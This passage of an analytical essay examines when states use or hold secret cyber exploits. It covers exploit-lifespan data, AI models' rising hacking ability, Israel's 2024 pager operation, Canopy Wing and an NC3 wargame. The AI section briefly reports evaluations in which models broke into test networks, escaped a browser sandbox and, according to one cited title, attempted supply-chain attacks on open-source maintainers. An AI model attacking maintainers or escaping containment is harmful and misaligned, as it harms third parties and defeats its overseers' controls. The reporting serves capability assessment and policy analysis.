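| Ablon and Bogart, stockpile | 5.76% a year | 0.94 | 3 or more |
| Ablon and Bogart, mean life | 6.9 years | 0.87 | 3 or more |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% a year | 0.87 | 3 or more |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% a year | 0.78 | 2 or 3 or more (nearly equal) |
| Ablon and Bogart, bought exploits that died | 1.4 years | 0.50 | 1 or 2 or more (nearly equal) |
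| Brown | 1 year | 0.37 | 1 or more |

The competing estimates that outsiders find 6 or 13 per cent of a stockpile each year give the same threshold, which falls to 1 only if exploits last little more than a year. A holder who believes RAND should therefore let minor occasions pass, while one who believes Brown should use the exploit at the first opportunity. With the steeper payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the long-lived exploit is worth saving for a payoff of 16 and the short-lived one for a payoff of 4, so even Brown's estimate doesn't always favour immediate use.

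Both estimates support Axelrod's point that a short crisis gives little reason to rush. An exploit with a mean life of 6.9 years has a 98 per cent chance of surviving the next six weeks, and one with a mean life of a year has an 89 per cent chance. The mean life would have to fall to about two months for the chance of losing the exploit within six weeks to reach 50 per cent.

An exploit can stop working while its flaw is still secret. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because the code changed, and that rediscovery was less common. The survival estimate of 6.9 years left out the 21 exploits that code changes had disabled, so it may be too long for a target that always runs the newest version. But many organisations take months to install a patch, and an exploit keeps working against them after the flaw is public.

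The assumption that use halves an exploit's chance of survival may be too pessimistic. None of the researchers believed that a customer's use had exposed one of their exploits. This is weak evidence, because they rarely learn what customers do with the exploits. But if they are right, *S* is close to *P*, and even a long-lived exploit is worth using when the stakes are low.

### What AI has changed

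The newest exploits in RAND's data date from 2015, when finding flaws depended on scarce human experts. AI models can now search for flaws by themselves, so RAND's figures may be a poor guide to 2026.

AI models have improved quickly at this work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the projection. In April, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a model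 from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI soon reached a similar level.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It wanted to see whether a model could find and exploit a route by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and took about five hours. According to AISI, neither model had human help.

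The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The test measured whether a model could get through a network, not how many new software flaws it could find.

Other tests come closer to that. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, had GPT-6 Astra attack real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 39 per cent of hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the hardest class. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own testing, Astra found two zero-days unaided during an exercise on recently disclosed flaws. It also escaped from a browser's protective sandbox and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks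 Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding calls it OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, one way to meet that threshold is to develop working zero-days for many hardened real-world systems without human help.

There are fewer counts of flaws found in ordinary use. Microsoft said its AI system MDASH had found 16 of the flaws that Microsoft patched in one monthly update in May 2026, according to *AI cybersecurity updates for MDASH, Mythos, and GPT-5.5* (2026), a page on thevergetoday.pages.dev that appears to be a copy of an item from the Verge.

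These results show that AI models can find and exploit flaws and are quickly getting better at it. The claim that exploits now don't last as long is an inference. Nobody appears to have repeated RAND's survival study on recent exploits or published how often different AI models find the same flaw. There are also no good public figures on whether AI has shortened the time between a flaw's discovery and its repair.

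Still, the inference is reasonable, because AI adds so many searchers. Ablon and Bogart point out that several searchers can find the same flaw, even a deeply buried one, if they all search in the same way. Models trained on similar material may well search alike. The ability to search is also spreading. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the weakly defended network in one of ten attempts.

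If only the best model can find a flaw today but an open-weight model can find it six months from now, exploits may stay secret for months instead of years. This lag is only a rough guide. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability, and competing laboratories with equally good models could find the same flaw today.

Software may also contain so many flaws that two models searching the same program mostly find different ones. There would then be more exploits, but each would last nearly as long as before. Patches also take time to have an effect. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. An attacker with that ability can study a newly announced flaw and exploit it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

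### Perishable but replaceable

Faster discovery also makes a lost exploit easier to replace. Among BUSBY's exploits, the median time from finding a flaw to a working exploit was 22 days, and 71 per cent took a month or less. Finding the flaw usually took longer. If AI can do both jobs in hours or days, a holder who loses one exploit may soon have another.

The Axelrod–Iliev model needs only a small change to account for replacement exploits. Let *R* be the chance that a holder who has lost an exploit will have an equally good one by the following year. The holder should now use the exploit when *s* is greater than *w*(*P* − *S*)(1 − *R*)*V*. As *R* rises towards 1, this threshold falls towards zero, which favours early use. But letting an exploit expire unused also matters less, because the holder loses only *w*(1 − *R*)*V*.

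For RAND's 6.9-year exploit and the fair die, the best threshold without replacement is 3, and losing the exploit leaves the holder worse off by about 5.6. If *R* is 0.9, the best threshold drops to 1 and the loss to about 2.1. The holder should therefore be more willing to spy and sabotage on smaller occasions, and has less reason to do something drastic when an exploit is about to expire.

For A, in the dispute over the strait, the drastic step would be war. Suppose A's engineers have a nine-in-ten chance of finding a new trick soon after B replaces its model. Waiting then puts only about a tenth of A's advantage at risk, apart from the gap before the new trick is ready. If the netting was a lucky find that A doesn't expect to repeat, nearly all of the advantage is at risk. (How long such tricks last against AI models is a separate matter, since none of the figures here come from attacks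 on them.)

How easily A can replace an exploit depends heavily on the target. Anyone can download a browser and have an AI model attack it for hours. To do the same with a rival's air defence computer, the attacker first needs a copy of the software, and perhaps the machine it runs on. Ablon and Bogart list obtaining the device and building a test laboratory among the things that make exploits expensive, and a cheaper search removes neither cost. Exploits are probably hardest to replace for the military systems that would matter most in a war.

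B's engineers can use the same AI tools to look for flaws in their own systems. If they repair flaws faster than A can find new ones, A's exploit won't last and A may never be able to replace it, which gives A the strongest reason to act early. A could be in a similar position if it had a better model than B but expected B to catch up within months, because it might then lose its ability to find new exploits against B. No measurements so far show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from these tools.

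### Keeping a flaw or disclosing it

A government that finds a flaw can keep it secret or tell the software's maker. Telling the maker protects everyone who uses the product but eventually makes the exploit useless. In the United States, agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. They weigh what the flaw is worth to spies and police against the chance that someone else will find it and use it on Americans.

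Ablon and Bogart's figures can support either keeping a flaw secret or disclosing it. If rediscovery is rare, disclosing one flaw protects few people, so keeping it secret may be reasonable. But someone who fears a severe attack may consider any chance of an enemy finding the same flaw too high. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if flaws live long enough and rediscovery is rare enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. The National Security Agency has claimed that it discloses 91 per cent of the flaws it finds, though Motherboard thinks the figure refers to the agency's own procedure. The percentage also does not show how valuable the other 9 per cent were.

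If AI does make rediscovery more common, the case for disclosure grows stronger, because a government that keeps a flaw secret is more likely to leave its own citizens open to attack through it. That reasoning applies to software that people on both sides use. Nobody in A relies on B's launcher-finding model, so revealing the netting would protect none of A's people, and A can either use the trick or wait until it stops working.

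## One secret penetration used early, one never used: Hezbollah's pagers and Soviet command links

Israel faced a choice like A's in September 2024. Thousands of members of Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon, were carrying pagers with explosives that Israeli intelligence had hidden in the battery packs. Israel detonated the pagers six days after learning that some had gone to Iran for inspection. The operation exploited the way Hezbollah bought equipment and neither used nor attacked AI. The case is still useful because Israel's leaders believed that a secret advantage was about to vanish and knew that using it could bring on a much larger war.

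### From a plan for war to a date in September

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, began slipping booby-trapped walkie-talkies into Lebanon in 2015, according to The Washington Post. For nine years it used them only to listen to Hezbollah, saving the explosives for a future crisis. Hezbollah later bought 5,000 rigged pagers through a saleswoman who knew nothing of the plot, and began handing them out in February 2024. A former Israeli official cited in Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* said Israel had planned to set off the pagers as the surprise opening blow of an all-out war.

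Such a war looked possible in October 2023, when Hezbollah began firing rockets at northern Israel the day after Hamas attacked the south. The defence minister, Yoav Gallant, wanted a large offensive in Lebanon, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu chose to focus on Gaza. Gallant later said the decision not to set off the devices at that time was Israel's greatest missed security opportunity since its founding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Netanyahu and Gallant spar over Hezbollah pager operation* (2025).

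David Barnea, the head of Mossad, answered that waiting had made the attack more damaging. He said Hezbollah had ten times as many pagers and twice as many walkie-talkies in September 2024 as when it entered the war (The Jewish Press, 2025). A New York Times investigation partly supports him. It found that the devices were not all in place in October 2023, according to a summary in The Times of Israel, *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*.

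Waiting also gave Hezbollah more time to notice, and Israel used force to prevent that. Earlier in 2024 an Israeli drone killed a Hezbollah technician who suspected that the walkie-talkies contained explosives. In Ynet's *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026), Gallant says that Israel killed a Hezbollah member who had become suspicious, probably the same man, and destroyed testing equipment, and that it hit other targets to hide the purpose of the strikes. Cregor (2026), in *How Israel assassinated the Hezbollah operative who uncovered the pager plot*, adds that the security services passed the killing off as mistaken identity. Axelrod and Iliev's model takes an exploit's persistence as given, but Israel increased it with air strikes, each of which could have provoked the war it was not yet ready to fight.

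The main dates of 2024 run as follows.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August | Barnea and the heads of military intelligence are urging a short campaign to cripple Hezbollah's rocket forces and push it back from the border | The Times of Israel |
| 11 September | Israel learns that Hezbollah has sent some devices to Iran for inspection | The Times of Israel |
| 12 September | Netanyahu meets his intelligence advisers, and most of Israel's top elected officials first hear of the pagers | The Washington Post |
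| 16 September | Netanyahu and his security chiefs meet to decide whether to "use it or lose it" | The Times of Israel |
| 17 September | The pagers explode across Lebanon and Syria | The Washington Post |
| 18 September | The walkie-talkies explode | The Washington Post |
| 27 September | After days of heavy air strikes, Israel bombs a bunker in Beirut and kills Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah | The Times of Israel |
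| Late November | Israel and Hezbollah agree to a ceasefire | The Times of Israel |

The decision was close. Some senior officers warned of full escalation with Hezbollah while the army was still fighting in Gaza, and others feared a massive missile attack that Iran might join. One political official told Mossad that Israel could not decide to escalate in Lebanon "while counting on a toy". Israel Hayom (2025) names Gallant and the chief of the general staff, Herzi Halevi, as the doubters and reports that Netanyahu sided with Barnea against them. Barnea recalled, in remarks carried by Israel National News, that Netanyahu had gone against the prevailing opinion in the room.

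The pagers wounded thousands of people and killed about 30, by the count in *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work* (Superville, 2024). The air campaign that followed killed thousands. Israel sent ground forces into Lebanon within days of Nasrallah's death.

### How far the deadline moved the date, and the war

Fear of discovery almost certainly brought the detonation forward. American officials gave Axios this explanation within about a day of the blasts, before anyone knew how the operation would turn out. But they were repeating what Israel had told them, and Israel had a reason to claim urgency because it had kept the operation secret from the United States. Netanyahu later told a conference in Jerusalem that Israel had meant to use the pagers in an invasion of Lebanon planned for October, according to All Israel News. If that is right, fear of discovery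 moved the detonation forward by two to six weeks.

The published accounts don't fully agree. In Ynet's *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*, Netanyahu says he learned in the third week of September that three pagers were in Iran and that scanning them would take a day. According to The New York Times, Israel learned of the inspection on 11 September, which would mean that it waited nearly a week even though the scan would take only a day. The pagers may not have reached the scanner yet, or Netanyahu may have compressed the timeline. A scan might also have found nothing. Israeli officials told The Washington Post that the explosive was almost undetectable even in a dismantled pager, and that Hezbollah had probably taken some apart already. Israel acted on its estimate of the danger, which nobody outside Iran and Hezbollah can check.

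The Israeli military's account puts more emphasis on the course of the war. Fabian's *IDF says it helped plan exploding pager operation* reports that the army had advised holding the pagers until the northern front replaced Gaza as the main one. This advice explains why the pagers stayed unused from October 2023 to the summer of 2024, but not why Israel chose 17 September over some day in October. The army also published its account in December 2024, when many wanted credit for a famous success, and its own chief had reportedly been one of the doubters. The two accounts are compatible if the army's advice governed the long wait and the inspection in Iran ended it.

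It is harder to say whether the deadline changed the timing of the war. Israel and Hezbollah had been exchanging fire for eleven months, and the rockets had displaced about 60,000 Israelis. In August, intelligence chiefs were calling for a campaign. Shortly before the pagers exploded, the government made the return of displaced northerners an official war aim. USIP's *Israeli Cyberattacks Cripple Hezbollah* describes the attack as a sign of a growing shift from Gaza to the north. This suggests that a larger war was coming anyway and that the deadline brought it forward by the same few weeks.

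But the evidence for the October plan is mainly Netanyahu's word, given after the operation had succeeded, and it is uncertain whether the invasion would have gone ahead. American diplomats were still pressing for a separate ceasefire in Lebanon, which senior Israelis said they supported, while Nasrallah insisted on a ceasefire in Gaza first. On 17 September Israel's leaders had still not agreed on whether to kill Nasrallah, because they expected his death to lead to all-out war. The Washington Post reports that the success of the pagers convinced them that they could break Hezbollah. So the operation may have made the war bigger than planned, but if so, the cause was its success rather than its approaching expiry.

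The politicians who have talked about the timing all have reputations to protect. Netanyahu dismissed Gallant in November 2024 and has cited the pager attack as proof of his own nerve. In Naharnet's *Eisenkot claims worked on attack '50 times bigger' than pagers operation* (2026), Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief and then Netanyahu's main election rival, accuses Netanyahu of delaying a far larger version of the plan.

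Israel could hardly use the pagers early without also widening the war early. Mossad had built them as an opening blow, so much of their value lay in what the air force could do while Hezbollah was in confusion. Setting them off without a further attack would have used up the surprise and still left Israel facing whatever retaliation Hezbollah could manage. An exploit meant for routine spying, or for slow sabotage like Stuxnet's, would not have created the same pressure to follow it with a military campaign.

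The rule from the Axelrod–Iliev model, with the losses from war added, fits the decision reasonably well. The holder should act if *s* is greater than *c* + *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. Exploding a pager destroys it, so *S* was zero. Through the first half of 2024, *P* was fairly high and *V* rose with every pager Hezbollah handed out, which favoured waiting. Once devices reached Iran, *P* fell towards zero, and so did the whole second term. That left only *c*, the loss from a wider war, which the people who favoured a campaign expected to bear in October anyway. For a country at peace, *c* would have been the entire loss from starting a war, and the pagers are no evidence that a deadline would outweigh that loss.

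According to The Times of Israel, Israel decided to kill Nasrallah after learning of a plan to move him to a bunker that would have been harder to hit. Mossad had known his whereabouts for years but had not acted because it expected an assassination to start a war. By 27 September, when Israel killed him, that war had largely started, so there was less reason to wait.

### Canopy Wing

The second case is a secret that its owners apparently never used. Canopy Wing was an American programme of the early 1980s for crippling Soviet military communications, including the links that controlled nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, list its features as they appeared in classified documents that reached an East German intelligence officer. They included:

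- microscopic carbon fibres to short-circuit communications and weapons;
- jamming immediately before an attack, so that the Soviet Union could not order a counterattack;
- precision weapons to destroy command bunkers;
- computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines;
- interference from the transmitters of Radio Free Europe and Voice of America.

Only some of these are exploits in the strict sense of relying on a hidden weakness, which bombing a bunker does not require. A fake voice is an exploit because it works only while a submarine's crew can't tell it from a real one.

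The evidence for all this is thin and comes from the side that stole the documents. Green and Long (2017) write in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that, according to East German sources, the United States "allegedly" developed the programme. Accounts of James Hall, an American signals analyst who served in West Berlin and sold secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union from 1983 to 1988, include Canopy Wing among them. Checking is difficult because East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its files shortly before German unification, as Benjamin Fischer notes in *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer). It is fairly credible that documents describing such a programme existed and reached East Berlin. It is unknown how much of it the Americans had built, whether it would have worked, or whether any war plan relied on it.

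Warsaw Pact officials who learned of the programme later recalled that it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines" (quoted in Lindsay 2019, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*). They had some reason to make it sound important, since they were describing their own service's greatest intelligence success. Green and Long think the Soviet Union may have fixed the weaknesses in its nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

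The news would have reached people who already feared a surprise attack. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, had begun Project RYaN, a worldwide watch for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. Its list of indicators eventually grew to 292, including significant changes in communications. RYaN began two years before Hall started spying. If he was the source, news of Canopy Wing can't have prompted RYaN, but it may have seemed to confirm the fear behind it.

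Fischer argues that the alert implies a Soviet plan to strike first on warning. B would feel the same pressure to strike first in the strait. Other evidence suggests less alarm. The East German spymaster Markus Wolf and his officers considered the project a waste of time, and Yuri Andropov, who started it, said privately in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

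The fact that nobody used Canopy Wing is weak evidence of how well states resist temptation. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that it made sense only together with an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. If the Soviets had only lost their communications for a while, they would have restored them and expected the worst, and the restoration would have made the old intelligence about their networks worthless. The Americans would have had one chance, and taking it meant nuclear war, so *c* in the formula was enormous.

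Washington probably had no sense of a deadline either. If Hall was the source, the Americans may not have known that the secret was out until they caught him in 1988, after the Soviet Union had had years to make repairs. Israel knew that its secret was in danger because it was watching Hezbollah so closely. A state that doesn't notice it is losing an exploit is under no pressure to use it, so the argument about striking early applies only to states that can foresee the loss, or think they can.

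### Why the holder can't simply threaten

The United States would have found it hard to use Canopy Wing as a threat. Suppose an American president had warned the Soviet leaders in 1983 that he could speak to their submarines in their own admirals' voices. They could have dismissed this as a bluff unless he gave details, and enough detail to convince them would have let them remove the threat by changing their procedures for authenticating orders.

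Gartzke and Lindsay call this the *cyber commitment problem*. In a commitment problem, a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep to it later. Here that side is the target. B might promise that if A reveals the flaw, B will leave it unfixed and negotiate on the basis of A's new strength, but A would be foolish to believe this. Gartzke and Lindsay give Pearl Harbor as an older example. Japan could not use its planned attack as a threat, because the United States would have dispersed its fleet.

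Unlike a secret penetration, nuclear missiles remain a threat after the enemy learns about them. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square, and the Americans still had no way to stop them all. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness did much to prevent war between the two countries, since each could see roughly what a war would do to it.

Secrecy can cause a war that openness would prevent. Suppose that, as in the earlier bargaining example, the strait is worth 100 and both governments think A would win a war half the time, but war now costs each side 15. Both would then prefer any deal that gives A between 35 and 65 to fighting.

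A now finds an exploit that raises its chance of winning to 85 per cent. Fighting is worth 85 − 15 = 70 to A, so A will accept no less. B doesn't know about the exploit and still offers at most 65, so the two sides fight, although the war destroys 30 that they could have shared. If B knew about the exploit but could not fix it, B would expect 15 − 15 = 0 from a war and would accept any deal that gave A between 70 and 100. But A would have to reveal the exploit to reach such a deal, and B would then repair the flaw. A's chance of winning would drop back to 50 per cent, and the range of acceptable deals would again be 35 to 65. A therefore does better to keep the exploit secret and fight for 70 than to reveal it and settle for at most 65.

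| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will concede to A | Room for a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploit | 35 | 65 | Yes |
| Secret exploit | 70 | 65 | No |
| B knows of the exploit and can't repair the flaw | 70 | 100 | Yes |
| B knows of the exploit and repairs the flaw | 35 | 65 | Yes |

With these numbers, the exploit closes the range only if it adds more than 30 percentage points to A's chance of winning. An exploit that raised A's chance to 70 per cent would still leave deals between 55 and 65.

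War also requires B to be largely unaware that A might have the exploit, at least if A makes the final demand. Suppose B thinks there is a one-in-seven chance that A has the 85 per cent exploit. B then puts A's overall chance of winning at 55 per cent and will concede up to 70, which is just enough to satisfy an A that has the exploit. But A could make the same demand without one. If B makes the final offer instead, suspicion does less to prevent war. B can offer A 35 and keep 65 if A has no exploit, or offer 70 and keep 30 for certain. The low offer gives B more on average until B's suspicion reaches about 54 per cent, but it leads to war whenever A has the exploit.

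### If the exploit expires next month

If the exploit lasts indefinitely, A has a reason to fight but doesn't need to hurry, because a war next month would also be worth 70. A can let the talks run and see whether B's offer improves or circumstances change. But if B is going to replace its model next month, a war after that would be worth only 35 to A. If A expects the two sides to split the strait evenly at that point, waiting is worth 50 and fighting now is worth 70, so A attacks this month.

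A deadline also makes weaker exploits dangerous. With a 70 per cent chance of winning, A could demand 60 today, and B, which will concede up to 65, ought to accept. But governments often stall, and B knows of no reason to hurry. Normally A could wait. With the exploit about to expire, A must choose between a war worth 55 now and a settlement worth 50 later. It can't explain its hurry without revealing the exploit, and an unexplained ultimatum looks like a bluff.

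Even openness may not prevent a war if the flaw is temporary. Suppose B learns of the flaw but can't repair it until next month. B would agree to give A 80 today, since it expects nothing from a war. When the new model arrives, B's prospects recover, and it can threaten to fight unless A returns some of the gains. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that a rival can repudiate a bargain won with a temporary cyber advantage as soon as the advantage fades. A would want something B could not take back, such as a fortified island that would keep A's odds high after the exploit was gone. If B had nothing like that to give, A might still attack, even though each side knew exactly how strong the other was.

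Israel could not have shown Hezbollah a rigged pager to get better terms, because Hezbollah would have thrown the rest away within hours. Nasrallah, meanwhile, refused to stop fighting without a ceasefire in Gaza. According to Israeli intelligence, he doubted to the end that Israel would try to kill him, because he thought it did not want all-out war. He overestimated his own strength as he bargained, but he also had political reasons to stand by Hamas, so he might have refused a separate ceasefire even if he had judged his strength correctly.

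### What the target notices

Suppose instead that the war would be nuclear and would cost each side 500. Neither would fight for a prize worth 100, however good its chance of winning, so an exploit that only improved A's odds would change nothing. Gartzke and Lindsay are concerned with exploits against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. Such an exploit might prevent B from launching most of its missiles. A's expected loss could then fall from 500 to 10, and A would rather fight than give way. B doesn't know about the exploit and still believes war would cost A 500, so it takes A's threats for a bluff, and both sides stand firm and raise the stakes.

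The outcome depends heavily on what B finds out. Gartzke and Lindsay sort the possibilities as follows.

| What B notices | A has not penetrated B's NC3 | A has penetrated B's NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war |
| A penetration it can't repair | A can bluff, or B may launch before it loses its weapons | A can extract concessions, or B may launch before it loses its weapons |
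| A penetration it repairs | Mistrust drives a spiral of hostility | Mistrust drives a spiral of hostility |

Most earlier writers worried about the middle row, in which B discovers that it is losing control of its weapons and feels it must use them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that danger but think the top right-hand cell is worse. A state that discovers a hole in its defences learns that it is weaker than it thought and may compromise, whereas a state that discovers nothing will keep taking risks it would not take if it knew. They expect the problem to be worst between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state can get into the weak one's systems and the weak one is unlikely to notice.

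They assume that discovery ruins an exploit, but admit that this isn't always true. An attacker may have several ways in, or may have hidden devices in hardware that the target can't reach quickly. Such an exploit can serve as a threat until the target finishes the repair. They also describe the added risk of nuclear war as a slight increase in a minuscule risk, which matters only because nuclear war would be so terrible. The theory is based on reasoning, with Canopy Wing as an illustration, and a wargame later tested part of it.

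### When states show their secrets

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long suggest that the choice to reveal or conceal one depends on how unusual it is and how easily the rival could counter it. Both factors clearly favored concealing Canopy Wing, since the Americans had nothing to replace it with and the Soviet Union could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily.

In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. The release revealed that the Americans could listen to Soviet air defence, but they had other ways to do so, and new codes and procedures would have been expensive for a Soviet service that disliked change.

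In a third example, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this ability secret. A spy ring exposed it, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that in a long peacetime rivalry, a state is more likely to signal a secret capability when it could duplicate the capability and doubts that its rival can counter it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains that in a crisis or war, secrecy protects an advantage the state may need within days. In a long peacetime competition, a display of strength can impress allies and discourage rivals for years, which may be worth some loss of surprise. Holmes also objects to secrecy on practical grounds: forces seldom get to practise with a weapon that hardly anyone may know about,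 and it may fail when they finally use it.

Secrecy has a similar effect on political leaders. Green and Long report that even in classified wargames, players may hear only that a secret capability exists and will work. One participant called this "magic pixie dust". Green and Long warn that officials who know so little about a capability will be poorly prepared to fit it into policy. Most of Israel's top elected officials learned about the pagers five days before the detonation, and had to consider the weapon, its possible loss and a larger war in the same week.

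By Green and Long's reasoning, an approaching deadline should also make revealing a secret more attractive. A secret that will be worthless next month has little military value left, so its owner could reveal it to build a reputation. After the pagers exploded, American and Israeli officials told Axios that Hezbollah might hold back for a time, for fear of other penetrations it had not found. One of the retired Mossad agents in Superville's article says that Israel can't use the pagers again but has moved on to the next thing, and that its enemies will have to keep guessing. Israel gained this reputation for hidden penetrations by using the exploit. It might have gained some of it without killing anyone, by letting Hezbollah find the explosives, but it would have lost the opening blow.

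A state can also take a middle course by showing the effect and hiding the cause. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA still saw no sign of a Soviet system that could counter them. A could try something similar in the strait by parading twenty launchers that B's model had failed to report. B would then know that its model was missing launchers, though not why. But B could check its stored images of the places where the launchers had been, and every image would show the netting.

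## A wargame with secret access to a rival's nuclear command

No historical record exists of how a cabinet behaves when it holds a working exploit against a rival's nuclear command. As a substitute, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, gave such an exploit to players in a wargame. Their International Crisis Wargame ran for two years with 580 players in 115 teams. They held it at universities, the US Naval War College and Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand.

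Teams of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, was just as strong and could also deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. The two disputed Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people belonged to Other State's main ethnic group. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt there, sent in security forces and announced that it now ruled the region and would defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second, it invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering using them first. For each scenario, the team chose from sixteen actions and wrote a plan, and then each player filled in a survey.

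Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: an exploit against Other State's nuclear command system (NC3), a weakness in Our State's own NC3, both, or neither. Teams with the exploit read that it would very probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons and would be fairly hard to trace, but that nobody knew how long the effect or the access would last. Teams with the weakness read almost the same description of an exploit that Other State had against them, and they had no clear way to fix the weakness.

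The game tested three hypotheses. If fear drives escalation, teams with a weakness should use nuclear weapons soonest, before they lose the ability to. If uncertainty makes people careful, those teams should hold back. If misplaced confidence is the danger, the exploit should matter more than the weakness, and teams with an exploit should attack more.

### What the teams did

| Condition | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
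|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | about half as often | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | – | – | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | – | – | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, where teams mostly relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive moves. In the second, 81 per cent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert. The figure was almost 90 per cent among teams with an exploit and lowest among those with only a weakness. Nine per cent of all teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit.

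Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans for the second scenario. Nothing in their briefing suggested that Our State had such a tool, yet many built their plans around it. One team with neither an exploit nor a weakness proposed to deter a nuclear attack by hacking Other State's nuclear command.

Schneider and colleagues also found *counterforce*, meaning attacks meant to destroy or disable a rival's weapons, in 43 of the second-scenario plans. Twenty used the exploit against Other State's ability to launch. Another 19 combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes on nuclear sites. Only four relied on other means alone, and all four came from teams without an exploit. Gartzke and Lindsay's cyber commitment problem would predict this pairing of exploits with counterforce, since a state that can't threaten with a secret exploit has to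 use it while it works.

The overlap doesn't prove that the exploit caused the strikes, because a team determined to disarm its rival would probably want every available tool. The random assignment is better evidence, and Schneider and colleagues report that teams given an exploit and no weakness were more likely to choose air or maritime counterforce strikes.

Players most often said they had used the exploit to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought it less escalatory than bombing, because it was covert and Other State might not know whom to blame. That seems a poor guess, because a country that found in the middle of a war that it couldn't fire its nuclear weapons would have an obvious suspect and good reason to think a first strike was coming. Some of the teams that held off using the exploit saw this risk. Others were saving it for later, and one wanted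 to avoid unintended effects by leaving Other State's command working.

### Fear held the players back

The weakness had nearly the opposite effect of what the first hypothesis predicts. Among players whose team had only a weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. No team cited fear for its own NC3 in its plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

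Schelling's arithmetic seemed to imply the opposite, since a larger loss from being surprised cut B's tolerance for the risk of attack to 20 per cent. But that calculation left B's gain from its own surprise attack unchanged, and several players wrote that they doubted their weapons would launch at all. If that doubt reduces B's gain to zero, its tolerance rises back to 33 per cent. A vulnerability in a country's nuclear command makes a first strike look both more urgent and less useful, and these players seem to have given more weight to the loss of usefulness.

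Some of this restraint therefore came from a belief that the weapons wouldn't work. That restraint might disappear after a repair, or after a report that half of the missiles could still fly.

Fear did speed up the use of exploits, though not at first. In the first scenario, teams with both an exploit and a weakness used the exploit about half as often as teams with only an exploit, and 23 per cent of their players said the weakness had restrained their use of cyber operations. By the second scenario this caution had gone. One of these teams reasoned that it had to assume its own NC3 was compromised, so it would attack Other State's to buy time. In the strait example, such a state is both A and B. It hurries to use its exploit because it fears the other side's, but it doesn't necessarily hurry to use nuclear weapons.

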